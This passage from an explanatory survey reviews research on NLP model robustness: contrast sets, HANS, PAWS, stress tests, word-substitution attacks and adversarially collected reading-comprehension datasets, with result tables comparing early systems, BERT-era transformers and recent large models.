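| ROPES (applying a principle to a situation) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Consistency has to be lower than accuracy, because one mistake spoils a whole set. The results for ROPES show what it adds. Each of its 974 sets has one original and one edited item. If the originals are typical of the test set, RoBERTa answered the edited item correctly in only

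$$\frac{17.6}{47.7} \approx 37\%$$

of the cases where it had answered the original correctly. This is hardly better than its 32.5% on edited items overall. A correct answer to the original was thus poor evidence that RoBERTa could solve a slightly different version of the same problem.

The edits may also have made some items harder for people. On Quoref, human F1 fell 6.8 points, from 95.2 to 88.4, while XLNet's fell 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain almost half of XLNet's drop. On ROPES, people lost 3.0 points and RoBERTa lost 15.2. For the human scores, researchers on the project who had not written the edits answered samples of at least 100 items.

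A low score on contrast sets shows that a model hasn't mastered the task, but a high score doesn't prove mastery, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues made this point about challenge sets in general. Their study, like CheckList, included no early reading system such as BiDAF, so it doesn't show how much XLNet or RoBERTa had improved on those systems.

### Which tests had later models outgrown?

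By 2023 many researchers were still using these tests, often with BERT-base. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which tests were still difficult for stronger models, so they collected the pairs of training and test data, or *splits*, used to study robustness in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. They kept the 101 splits that had the most common training datasets. They then tested 19 models, averaging each model's results over three training runs where its size allowed.

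A split counted as no longer difficult if at least one model had over 90% accuracy on ordinary test data and lost at most three points on the other test set. Fourteen splits met this standard, and a small model was enough for most of them. None of the 14 involved reading comprehension, where no model both scored above 90 F1 on ordinary questions and did about equally well on texts from other sources.

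Challenge sets gave a more mixed picture. The table shows some of the reading-comprehension results.

| Test set | Best score | Loss from the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-hard | 92.5 | 1.3 |
| Reworded questions, ordinary | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| Reworded questions, misleading | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| Quoref | 64.1 | 27.7 |

SQuAD-hard consists of SQuAD questions that Sugawara and colleagues classed as hard in 2018. The best model did almost as well on these as on SQuAD in general. The large losses on NewsQA and Quoref are harder to interpret because the models were trained on SQuAD, and other datasets may have different conventions about how much text belongs in an answer. Some of the loss may therefore not reflect poor reading.

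Each row gives the best result that any sufficiently accurate model achieved on that test, so the rows don't all describe the same model. The best model on ordinary rewordings had an F1 of 94.0 on standard questions, while the best model on Quoref had 91.8.

Gupta and colleagues also ran CheckList on all 19 models. On the Quora task, every model was more than 89% accurate on ordinary question pairs, but the smallest model in the OPT family passed only 51% of the CheckList items. No model reached 95% accuracy on even half of the 53 tests, and on seven of them every model scored 60% or lower.

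Larger models generally did better, but increasing model size up to 13 billion parameters did not fix the failures. Within each family, the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score, and on some tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

The contrast-set test used Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and gave it eight worked examples per task. Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the 2020 models on Quoref and ROPES but not on BoolQ or DROP, although its ordinary scores were higher than theirs on nearly all the tasks. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering didn't improve consistency on any dataset. Flan-T5 had been trained on these datasets' ordinary examples, so the comparison should have favoured it.

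### Were word-substitution attacks as successful as reported?

Many reports that models are fragile came from attacks that replace words or letters until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, was one of the earliest such tests of BERT. It finds the words that most affect the model's prediction and replaces them with supposed synonyms.

The usual attack success rate counts every item on which the model was right before the change and wrong after it. But if a substitution changes the meaning, the new answer might be correct. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) explained in *The King is Naked* that attacks often take replacements from words with similar vectors, which can include opposites such as "good" and "bad". A model that kept calling a film review positive after such a swap would be wrong, yet the test would count it as robust.

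They also argued that word substitution covers too little of language. A model may treat "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" alike and still misread "an enjoyable thriller". They proposed to generate variants with a linguistic rule, such as negation, and to require that the model's performance stay about the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \geq p - \tau$$

Here $p$ is the model's performance on the task, $p'$ is its performance on the variants $S'$, and $\tau$ is the drop in performance we are willing to accept. The definition requires correct answers rather than unchanged ones, so it also works for changes that reverse the meaning.

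Gupta and colleagues measured how much the usual success rate exaggerates. They counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} [\text{model wrong}] \times [\text{correct label unchanged}] \times [\text{attack undetected}]$$

$C$ is the set of items the model originally got right, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, and a BERT classifier trained on TextFooler's output served as the attack detector.

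Three of the five attacks studied each changed the correct label in about 40% of the natural language inference items they altered, and a fourth did so in a larger share. TextFooler's success rate against one version of GPT-2 fell from 94.9% to 6%. The smallest fall on this task was 51.5 points, for an attack that alters letters instead of words.

The reported success rates were clearly too high, but the corrected rates can overstate how well the models read. A detector that blocks a strange sentence doesn't help the model understand it. The detector had also been trained on the attack whose success rate fell to 6%. GPT-4's judgements had an estimated error of 10 to 20%, and each success rate is based on 100 items. The changed labels matter more to whether old failures persisted in BERT, because they mean that some of its supposed errors under such attacks were not errors.

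### Spelling and negation in larger models

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested much larger models with a broader set of changes. They used GPT-4o to edit about 100 items for each kind of change, and people checked whether the edited items still made sense and whether the correct answer had changed. Their score counts how often a model moves from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

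$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model answered original item $i$ correctly and 0 if it didn't, $m_i$ is defined the same way for the edited item, and $N$ is the number of items. A lower score is better. The table shows results for school math word problems. The first three columns show versions of Llama 3.1 with different numbers of parameters.

| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
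|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Active to passive | 11 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Informal style | 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 | 7 | 9 |

Spelling errors had almost no effect once models reached 70 billion parameters, but negation was still difficult at 405 billion. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before answering, did better on negation, but it was still their worst category. With only 100 items, a difference of one or two points means little, so the negation results at 70 and 405 billion parameters are effectively the same.

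Unlike a spelling error, a negation often changes a problem's solution. For example, the total changes if "she bought three apples" becomes "she didn't buy three apples". Otmakhova and colleagues found that models failed to take such changes into account and saw this as a sign of memorisation. If so, the large models had mostly overcome oversensitivity to spelling but not overstability. But negation can also make a problem harder to solve, and the score doesn't separate the two causes.

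Another of their tasks, working out who a pronoun refers to, allows a comparison between BERT and GPT-5. When sentences were changed from active to passive, BERT scored 35.8 and GPT-5 scored 9.5. For negation, the scores were 25.5 and 22.4, a difference of about three items. BERT may have benefited from being fine-tuned on this task, which GPT-5 was not. Even so, progress on one kind of change evidently doesn't carry over to all the others.

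Spelling errors also still mattered on some tasks. They gave GPT-5 a score of 6.2 when it had to follow detailed writing instructions, compared with 1 on the mathematics problems. Negation gave it a score of 23.

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models depend on the exact wording or numbers of familiar mathematics problems. The researchers made five new versions of each of 248 problems by changing names or numbers. In some versions, they also added a sentence that was related to the problem and used a name from it, but was irrelevant to the answer. This is similar to AddSent, but milder. The table gives accuracy in English.

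| Model | Original | New numbers | New names and irrelevant sentence | New numbers and irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 95.6 | 81.6 | 93.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 96.2 | 93.2 |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 15 points, but GPT-5's and Gemini 3.0 Pro's by only about four. Adding the irrelevant sentence as well lowered GPT-5's accuracy by another 4.8 points and Gemini's by 1.2. The drops from new numbers could mean the models had memorised the published problems, though some of the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

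Xu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The performance of these models might drop less with more reasoning.

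## Why would pretraining remove some failures and leave others?

Misspelled words cause few errors in large pretrained models, but negation still causes many. Natural language inference is useful for studying why, because researchers have run the same tests on early systems and transformers. Pretraining might help by teaching a model more about words, or by helping it learn from the few training examples in which a shortcut fails. Failures might persist because the shortcut still gives the right answer on most of the fine-tuning data. These explanations differ in which failures they predict will persist.

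### The same stress tests for both generations

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began by reading sentence pairs that a leading recurrent network had misclassified. The pairs came from MultiNLI, a collection of about 433,000 premises and hypotheses from many kinds of text. In 29% of the errors, the amount of word overlap between the two sentences seemed to have misled the network. Negation words accounted for 13% and antonyms for 5%. Naik and colleagues then wrote programs that produce large numbers of items of each kind:

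- **Antonyms.** The program replaces a word with its opposite, so "justified itself by failure" becomes "justified itself by success". The correct label is always "contradiction".
- **Numbers.** The program changes a quantity. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement".
- **Padded premise.** The program adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- **Extra clause.** It adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis once.
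- **Extra negation.** It adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.

The added clauses are always true, so they don't change the correct label. Aspillaga and colleagues ran the tests on transformers and compared the results with those of two recurrent networks. The "stacked" network's errors inspired the tests. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Test | Plain recurrent | Stacked recurrent | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
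|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Antonyms | 13.2 | 15.1 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | 31.3 | 21.2 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| Padded premise | 49.7 | 48.2 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Extra clause | 57.0 | 47.2 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Extra negation | 51.4 | 39.5 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |

The transformers improved most on antonyms. Both recurrent networks scored far below guessing, probably because the two sentences in each pair share all but one word and the networks associated this overlap with entailment. Four other early systems scored between 6.3 and 36.4. The transformers scored 64 to 75 on a test where people agreed with the label only 86% of the time.

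The transformers lost less than 3% of their accuracy when the premise was padded. The plain recurrent network lost 29%, and even the most resistant of the six early systems lost 14%.

The transformers made no such progress on the extra negation. They lost 33 to 34% of their accuracy, compared with 27% for the plain recurrent network and 47% for the stacked one. Four of the six early systems lost a smaller share than any of the transformers. The transformers still scored higher on this test, but only because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

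### How much of the loss comes from the word "not"?

Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that transformers are fragile when an attack includes strong negation words. But their other results suggest that the word "not" causes only a small part of the loss. BERT lost 28.7 points when the attack added a negation and 24.8 when it added "and true is true", which contains no negation. RoBERTa lost 31.0 and 25.7 points. Only XLNet lost much more with the negation (29.2 points against 18.2).

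The wrong answers don't fit the familiar shortcut either. A model that associates "not" with contradiction should answer "contradiction" more often. Instead, BERT and XLNet labelled more than 90% of the entailed hypotheses "neutral", while RoBERTa labelled 85% of the neutral ones "entailment". (The paper doesn't define these percentages, but for BERT and XLNet they can't be shares of all errors, because the test doesn't contain enough entailed pairs.)

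BERT and XLNet may err here because an extra clause in a hypothesis usually adds information that the premise doesn't support, which would make "neutral" correct. But when Aspillaga and colleagues repeated "and true is true" up to five times, XLNet's accuracy rose again, almost to its original level. Perhaps a long repetition is easier to recognise as irrelevant.

The high loss therefore persists, but it's unclear whether the early systems made the same kind of error. Even RoBERTa and BERT, which have nearly the same design and similar scores, fail in opposite ways.

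### Why removing the premise at test time proves little

Aspillaga and colleagues also tested whether transformers exploit annotation artifacts, the accidental clues that crowdworkers leave in hypotheses. They trained the models on complete premise-hypothesis pairs, then removed the premise from the test items. The transformers scored 35.2 to 35.5%, about the same as always choosing the most common label (35.4%). The stacked recurrent network scored 45.2%. The researchers concluded that transformers don't exploit the artifacts.

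The test can't support this conclusion. A pair with no premise is unlike anything in the models' training data, so the models may have given the same label to every item. Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not" and the premise is about the same subject. Without a premise, the model would never use this shortcut, so the test would not detect it.

Training a model on only the hypotheses in MultiNLI would show how much the clues in them can help it, but not whether it relies on those clues when it also has the premise.

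Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did train models on partial inputs. In their task, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" comes with the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

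BERT-large's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71%. The most useful single clue was again "not". To measure such a clue, they counted how often it helps when it appears in only one of the two warrants:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{items where the correct warrant has the clue}}{\text{items where exactly one warrant has the clue}}$$

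The clue "not" applied to 64% of the items in the dataset. Its productivity was 61% across the dataset but only 52% on the test portion, so BERT must have used other clues as well. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, and concluded that BERT could exploit subtler combinations of words.

They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the fitting warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. With these copies added, every clue in the warrants points to the right answer as often as to the wrong one. BERT's best run fell to 53%, barely above guessing. As Benjamin Heinzerling noted in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), nobody chose these items to mislead BERT, so they aren't adversarial in the usual sense.

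BERT therefore beat the simpler models on the original test by making better use of the same kind of shortcut. The task has only 1,210 training examples, so the result may not apply to tasks with far more data.

### HANS and PAWS: the same words with a different meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested directly whether models take word overlap for entailment. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 template sentences and covers three versions of the shortcut:

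- **Word overlap.** The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept".

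The hypothesis follows in half of the items, and all the models got at least 93% of those right. The table gives accuracy on the other half, where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

| System | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (recurrent) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses grammatical trees) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
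| BERT (base) | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT did slightly better than the early systems but still nearly always chose "entailment". It failed every item that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both halves, so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, repeated the test on stronger models and included a BERT network without pretraining. They also trained the models on Quora question pairs and tested them on PAWS, a set of question pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" HANS scores here cover both halves,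 so always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT (base), not pretrained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT (base) | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT (large) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

HANS scores rose steadily, although they also vary between training runs. If RoBERTa-large got 97% of the entailed half right, as BERT did in the earlier study, its accuracy $x$ on the other half follows from

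$$\frac{97 + x}{2} = 77.1$$

which gives about 57%. The same calculation gives 28% for BERT-base. On PAWS, by contrast, pretraining made almost no difference.

### What better word knowledge explains

If pretraining helps mainly by teaching models about words, it should remove failures caused by not knowing words but leave those that occur when a model knows every word and has to work out how they fit together.

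The antonym results fit this explanation well, because the ready-made word vectors of the early systems barely distinguish opposites. As predicted, BERT can usually spot a contradiction when one word has changed to its opposite, but not when two nouns have swapped places. Most of the difficulty in PAWS also lies in word order.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports further support from a preliminary experiment. The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa on up to a billion words and tried to train them to recognise sentences that contain a pair of antonyms. None of these models learned the task, but the published RoBERTa-base, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, did.

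More pretraining text explains only part of the improvement. XLNet beat RoBERTa by more than ten points on the antonym stress test, and Aspillaga and colleagues suggested that training XLNet to predict words in random order might have helped.

Word knowledge also can't explain the gain on padded premises, because "true is true" contains no difficult words. The design of the network may matter more here. The early systems in the study compress each sentence into one vector of fixed length, so padding can crowd out useful information. A transformer can compare words in the two sentences directly. Running this test on a BERT network without pretraining would help separate the effect of the design from the effect of pretraining.

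### What the training data reward

Training is unlikely to remove a shortcut that works on the training examples. McCoy and colleagues searched MultiNLI's training data for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 where the hypothesis follows from the premise, as the word-overlap shortcut predicts, and 261 where it doesn't. Even these 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut for negation and keep the first.

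If this is the main cause, the failure should persist in any model trained on the same data and disappear when the data change. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a check that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, which is to train the model further on part of the challenge set and test it on the rest. If the model does well, its original training data probably lacked the necessary examples. If it still fails, the model may be unable to do the task.

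In a similar experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT and the recurrent ESIM got essentially every HANS item right. The model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the non-entailed word-overlap items right, because it can't distinguish "the judge called the lawyer" from "the lawyer called the judge". ESIM was able to learn the distinction, so its failure in 2019 came largely from the data.

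The models may have partly learned the templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some sentence types from the extra training, BERT did well on some of the withheld types but got 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. It had been trained only on passives that don't, and apparently generalized from these to all passives. On a separate test with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

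ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa were all trained on MultiNLI, yet their HANS scores range from 49 to 77. The training data alone can't explain that difference, so something about pretraining must make the same data more useful.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues proposed that pretrained models learn more from the rare examples in which a shortcut fails. They counted 727 such examples in MultiNLI, only about 0.2% of the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted fewer, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.

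To test the idea, they ranked the non-entailed training pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random left HANS accuracy unchanged, so the drop wasn't due to having less training data. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

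This experiment supports both explanations. The data must contain counterexamples, and the model must be able to learn from them. Without pretraining, BERT still scored 49.9 on HANS after training on all 727 counterexamples.

Learning from rare examples also takes time. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually stop after three or four passes, which is probably why McCoy and colleagues found a lower HANS score for BERT-base (about 54) than Tu and colleagues did (62.5). Part of a reported failure can therefore come from ending fine-tuning too early, which ordinary test data doesn't reveal.

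If this explanation is right, harder patterns require more counterexamples, and a failure will persist when the training data contain too few. PAWS appears to be such a case. The Quora data contain 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. When Tu and colleagues trained models on HANS items, all the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. With nearly 12,000 PAWS items, they improved slowly and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar.

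By the same reasoning, we would expect some progress on added sentences. In about a quarter of SQuAD questions, the sentence that shares the most words with the question doesn't contain the answer, so a model has many chances to learn that word overlap can be misleading. But few of these sentences were written to mislead, which may be why AddSent still lowered BERT's score considerably.

### How much pretraining changes a model's preferences

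Warstadt and colleagues studied what a model learns when two rules fit its training data equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the". Sentences in the second group have neither. A model can learn the grammatical rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the". Each test sentence has one feature but not the other.

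A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues combined four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks. They tested RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the published RoBERTa-base.

Most of the models could learn each rule when it was the only one that fitted the data. When both rules fitted, the models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base regularly followed the grammatical rule instead, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Models apparently need far less pretraining to recognise grammatical features than to rely on them.

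They also replaced a small part of the 10,000 training sentences with examples that contradict the surface rule:

| Pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Already in transition at 0% |

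These results may explain why Tu and colleagues saw such large differences on HANS. Counterexamples make up about 0.2% of MultiNLI, and BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words. If the thresholds were similar for natural language inference, that share would be just enough for BERT to start relying less on the shortcut, and more than enough for RoBERTa. The comparison is loose, because Warstadt and colleagues used artificial tasks and expected inference to require more pretraining than simple grammatical features do. Their models with less pretraining were also often smaller, so size may account for part of the trend.

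The preference also depends on the surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar. If this explanation is right, more pretraining will weaken shortcuts unevenly, and the ones a network learns most easily will last longest.

### Does robustness to unfamiliar text predict robustness to shortcuts?

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one source of text and tested them on another. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. When a recurrent network was trained on image captions, its correlation with human ratings fell from 75.7 (out of 100) on image captions to 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa's stayed at 94.

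Their reading-comprehension results are less clear. After training on CNN articles, the early system DocQA scored 9.3 points lower on Daily Mail articles than on CNN articles, while RoBERTa scored slightly higher. But DocQA did worse on the Daily Mail questions even when it had trained on the Daily Mail. We can allow for this by comparing exact-match scores on the same test articles.

| Test articles | Training articles | DocQA | BERT (base) | RoBERTa |
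|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | Daily Mail | 30.8 | 48.2 | 73.0 |
| Daily Mail | CNN | 29.7 | 46.7 | 72.2 |
| CNN | CNN | 39.0 | 53.2 | 71.5 |
| CNN | Daily Mail | 36.9 | 51.8 | 73.0 |

Training on the other source lowered DocQA's score by one or two points, about as much as it lowered BERT's. The two sources are evidently too similar to reveal much difference in robustness between the models.

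For natural language inference, BERT trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new telephone items and 82.3% on letters. These scores are weak evidence about whether BERT uses shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both kinds of text in the same way. McCoy and colleagues suspected that counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut are rare in all such data. If so, a shortcut that works on telephone conversations can also work on letters.

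Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that the amount of pretraining text alone explains why transformers are more robust. GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, and BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion. They suggested that the variety of the text and the task of predicting missing words may also matter. Larger versions of BERT were not consistently more robust in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, although they were more robust on HANS.

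Pretraining may even be a disadvantage when the data contain errors. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained transformers less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data. This might be because a model that learns readily from rare examples also learns readily from wrong ones, but their result doesn't establish that.

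### Shortcuts in models of 2025 and 2026

General-purpose models go through *post-training*, in which developers train a pretrained model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests whether misleading patterns in post-training data still matter. The experiments used Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and 10% or 90% of the training examples contained such a pattern.

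On one instruction-following task, models trained on pairs of better and worse answers averaged 40.1% accuracy with few misleading examples and 37.1% with many. The largest model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and the smallest's by 1.6, so greater size did not reduce the drop here. These differences are small, and on a harder task several models scored zero under both conditions, so their scores can't show whether the pattern holds there.

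These results fit the view that training data can reward shortcuts even in much larger models, but they don't show that models still use the shortcuts of 2018. A new model fine-tuned on the old datasets can still learn their clues, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* found those clues in the datasets again in 2026. For a model that answers from a prompt, the relevant counterexamples could be anywhere in its pretraining or post-training data, where they are much harder to count than the 261 pairs in MultiNLI.

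## Can questions written to defeat one model measure another?

An *adversarially collected test set* contains only questions that a particular model got wrong. To build one, researchers show a writer the model's answer to each new question and keep the question only if that answer is wrong. AddSent similarly keeps the sentence that hurts a system's performance most, but in adversarial collection people write the questions and can try any way of making the model fail.

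If a newer model fails on questions that an older one got wrong, the older model's failures may have carried over. But the older model's errors determined which questions are in the set, so the newer model's score also depends on how closely its errors resemble the older model's.

### One procedure, three models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) ran the same procedure against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD. A crowdworker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then answered the same question. If the model's answer scored above 40% F1 against the worker's, the model won and the worker tried again. A model could therefore win with "New York City" when the worker had marked "New York".

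Each run produced 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. Three other people answered the development and test questions, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded any question for which none of the three gave the writer's answer.

The workers tended to avoid questions that a system can answer by matching words. In samples of 100 questions each, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of the questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly.

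The table gives F1 for models trained on SQuAD. The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because this experiment allowed only one reference answer per question.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT (large) | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
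| Humans | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

BERT and RoBERTa correctly answered many of the questions that had defeated BiDAF. The questions written to defeat RoBERTa were hard for all three models. People also found them somewhat harder than the BiDAF questions, but the human score fell by only 5 points, while BERT's fell by 32.

BERT's lead over BiDAF depends on which model the question writers were trying to beat. It is 17 points on ordinary questions, 39 on questions written to beat BiDAF, 19 on those written to beat BERT and 12 on those written to beat RoBERTa. The 39-point lead overstates the progress between the two generations of models, because the questions written to beat BiDAF exclude every question that the original BiDAF answered well enough to beat the writer.

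BERT and RoBERTa show the same effect. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4 points on the BiDAF set, which was written against neither of them. Its lead grows to 8 points on the set written against BERT, but it trails by 2 on the set written against RoBERTa.

### Why the target model no longer scores zero

The three models that the workers tried to defeat score 0 on exact match on their own test sets. Their F1 is between 5 and 6, because a model's answer could overlap slightly with the correct one and still count as wrong. The higher scores in the table come from new copies of these models. Bartolo and colleagues trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples.

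On the test sets written against the original copies, the new copies averaged exact-match scores of 11.6 for BiDAF, 18.9 for BERT and 16.1 for RoBERTa. For BERT, the paper reports an F1 of 29.4 in this experiment and 35.9 in the comparison above, but doesn't explain the difference. Some of the original errors therefore came from one particular training run rather than from the model's design. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models as the adversary, so that the questions depend less on any one of them.

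### What models learn from the hard questions

Bartolo and colleagues also used the new questions for training. The next table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions of one kind.

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
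| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly improved its performance on the questions it found hard almost as much as training it on questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly. Many of RoBERTa's errors apparently came from the lack of such examples in SQuAD, which fits the earlier evidence that training data can preserve a shortcut. But the stronger the model the question writers had tried to defeat, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions after training on their questions.

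Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this drawback. When trained on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on ordinary questions and 74.1 on the set written against BiDAF, where it was only about 4 points below people. It still scored just 52.7 on the questions written against RoBERTa, slightly below BERT's 54.2.

BiDAF learned much less than BERT and RoBERTa from the same combined training data, scoring between 27 and 29 on the three adversarial sets. A lack of suitable examples therefore can't explain all of its failures.

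### Quoref: written against BERT, then tested on XLNet

When Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built Quoref, a dataset about pronouns and descriptions, they used BERT to keep crowdworkers from writing questions with obvious clues. In one passage, a group keeps a toucan and nicknames it "Amigo", and later Liz hides "him" in her dress. The question asks for the name of the character who hides in Liz's dress.

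The smaller version of BERT, trained on SQuAD, tried to answer each question as the worker wrote it. Workers could submit a question only if BERT's answer differed from theirs. Dasigi and colleagues then trained several models on Quoref itself and tested them:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| QANet (no pretraining) | 38.9 |
| BERT (base) | 66.4 |
| XLNet (base) | 70.5 |
| Humans | 93.4 |

Dasigi and colleagues pointed out that BERT trained only on SQuAD would have scored 0 on Quoref, because they had removed every question it could answer. After training on Quoref, the same kind of network scored 66.4. The zero therefore reflected the question selection and the training data, and didn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task.

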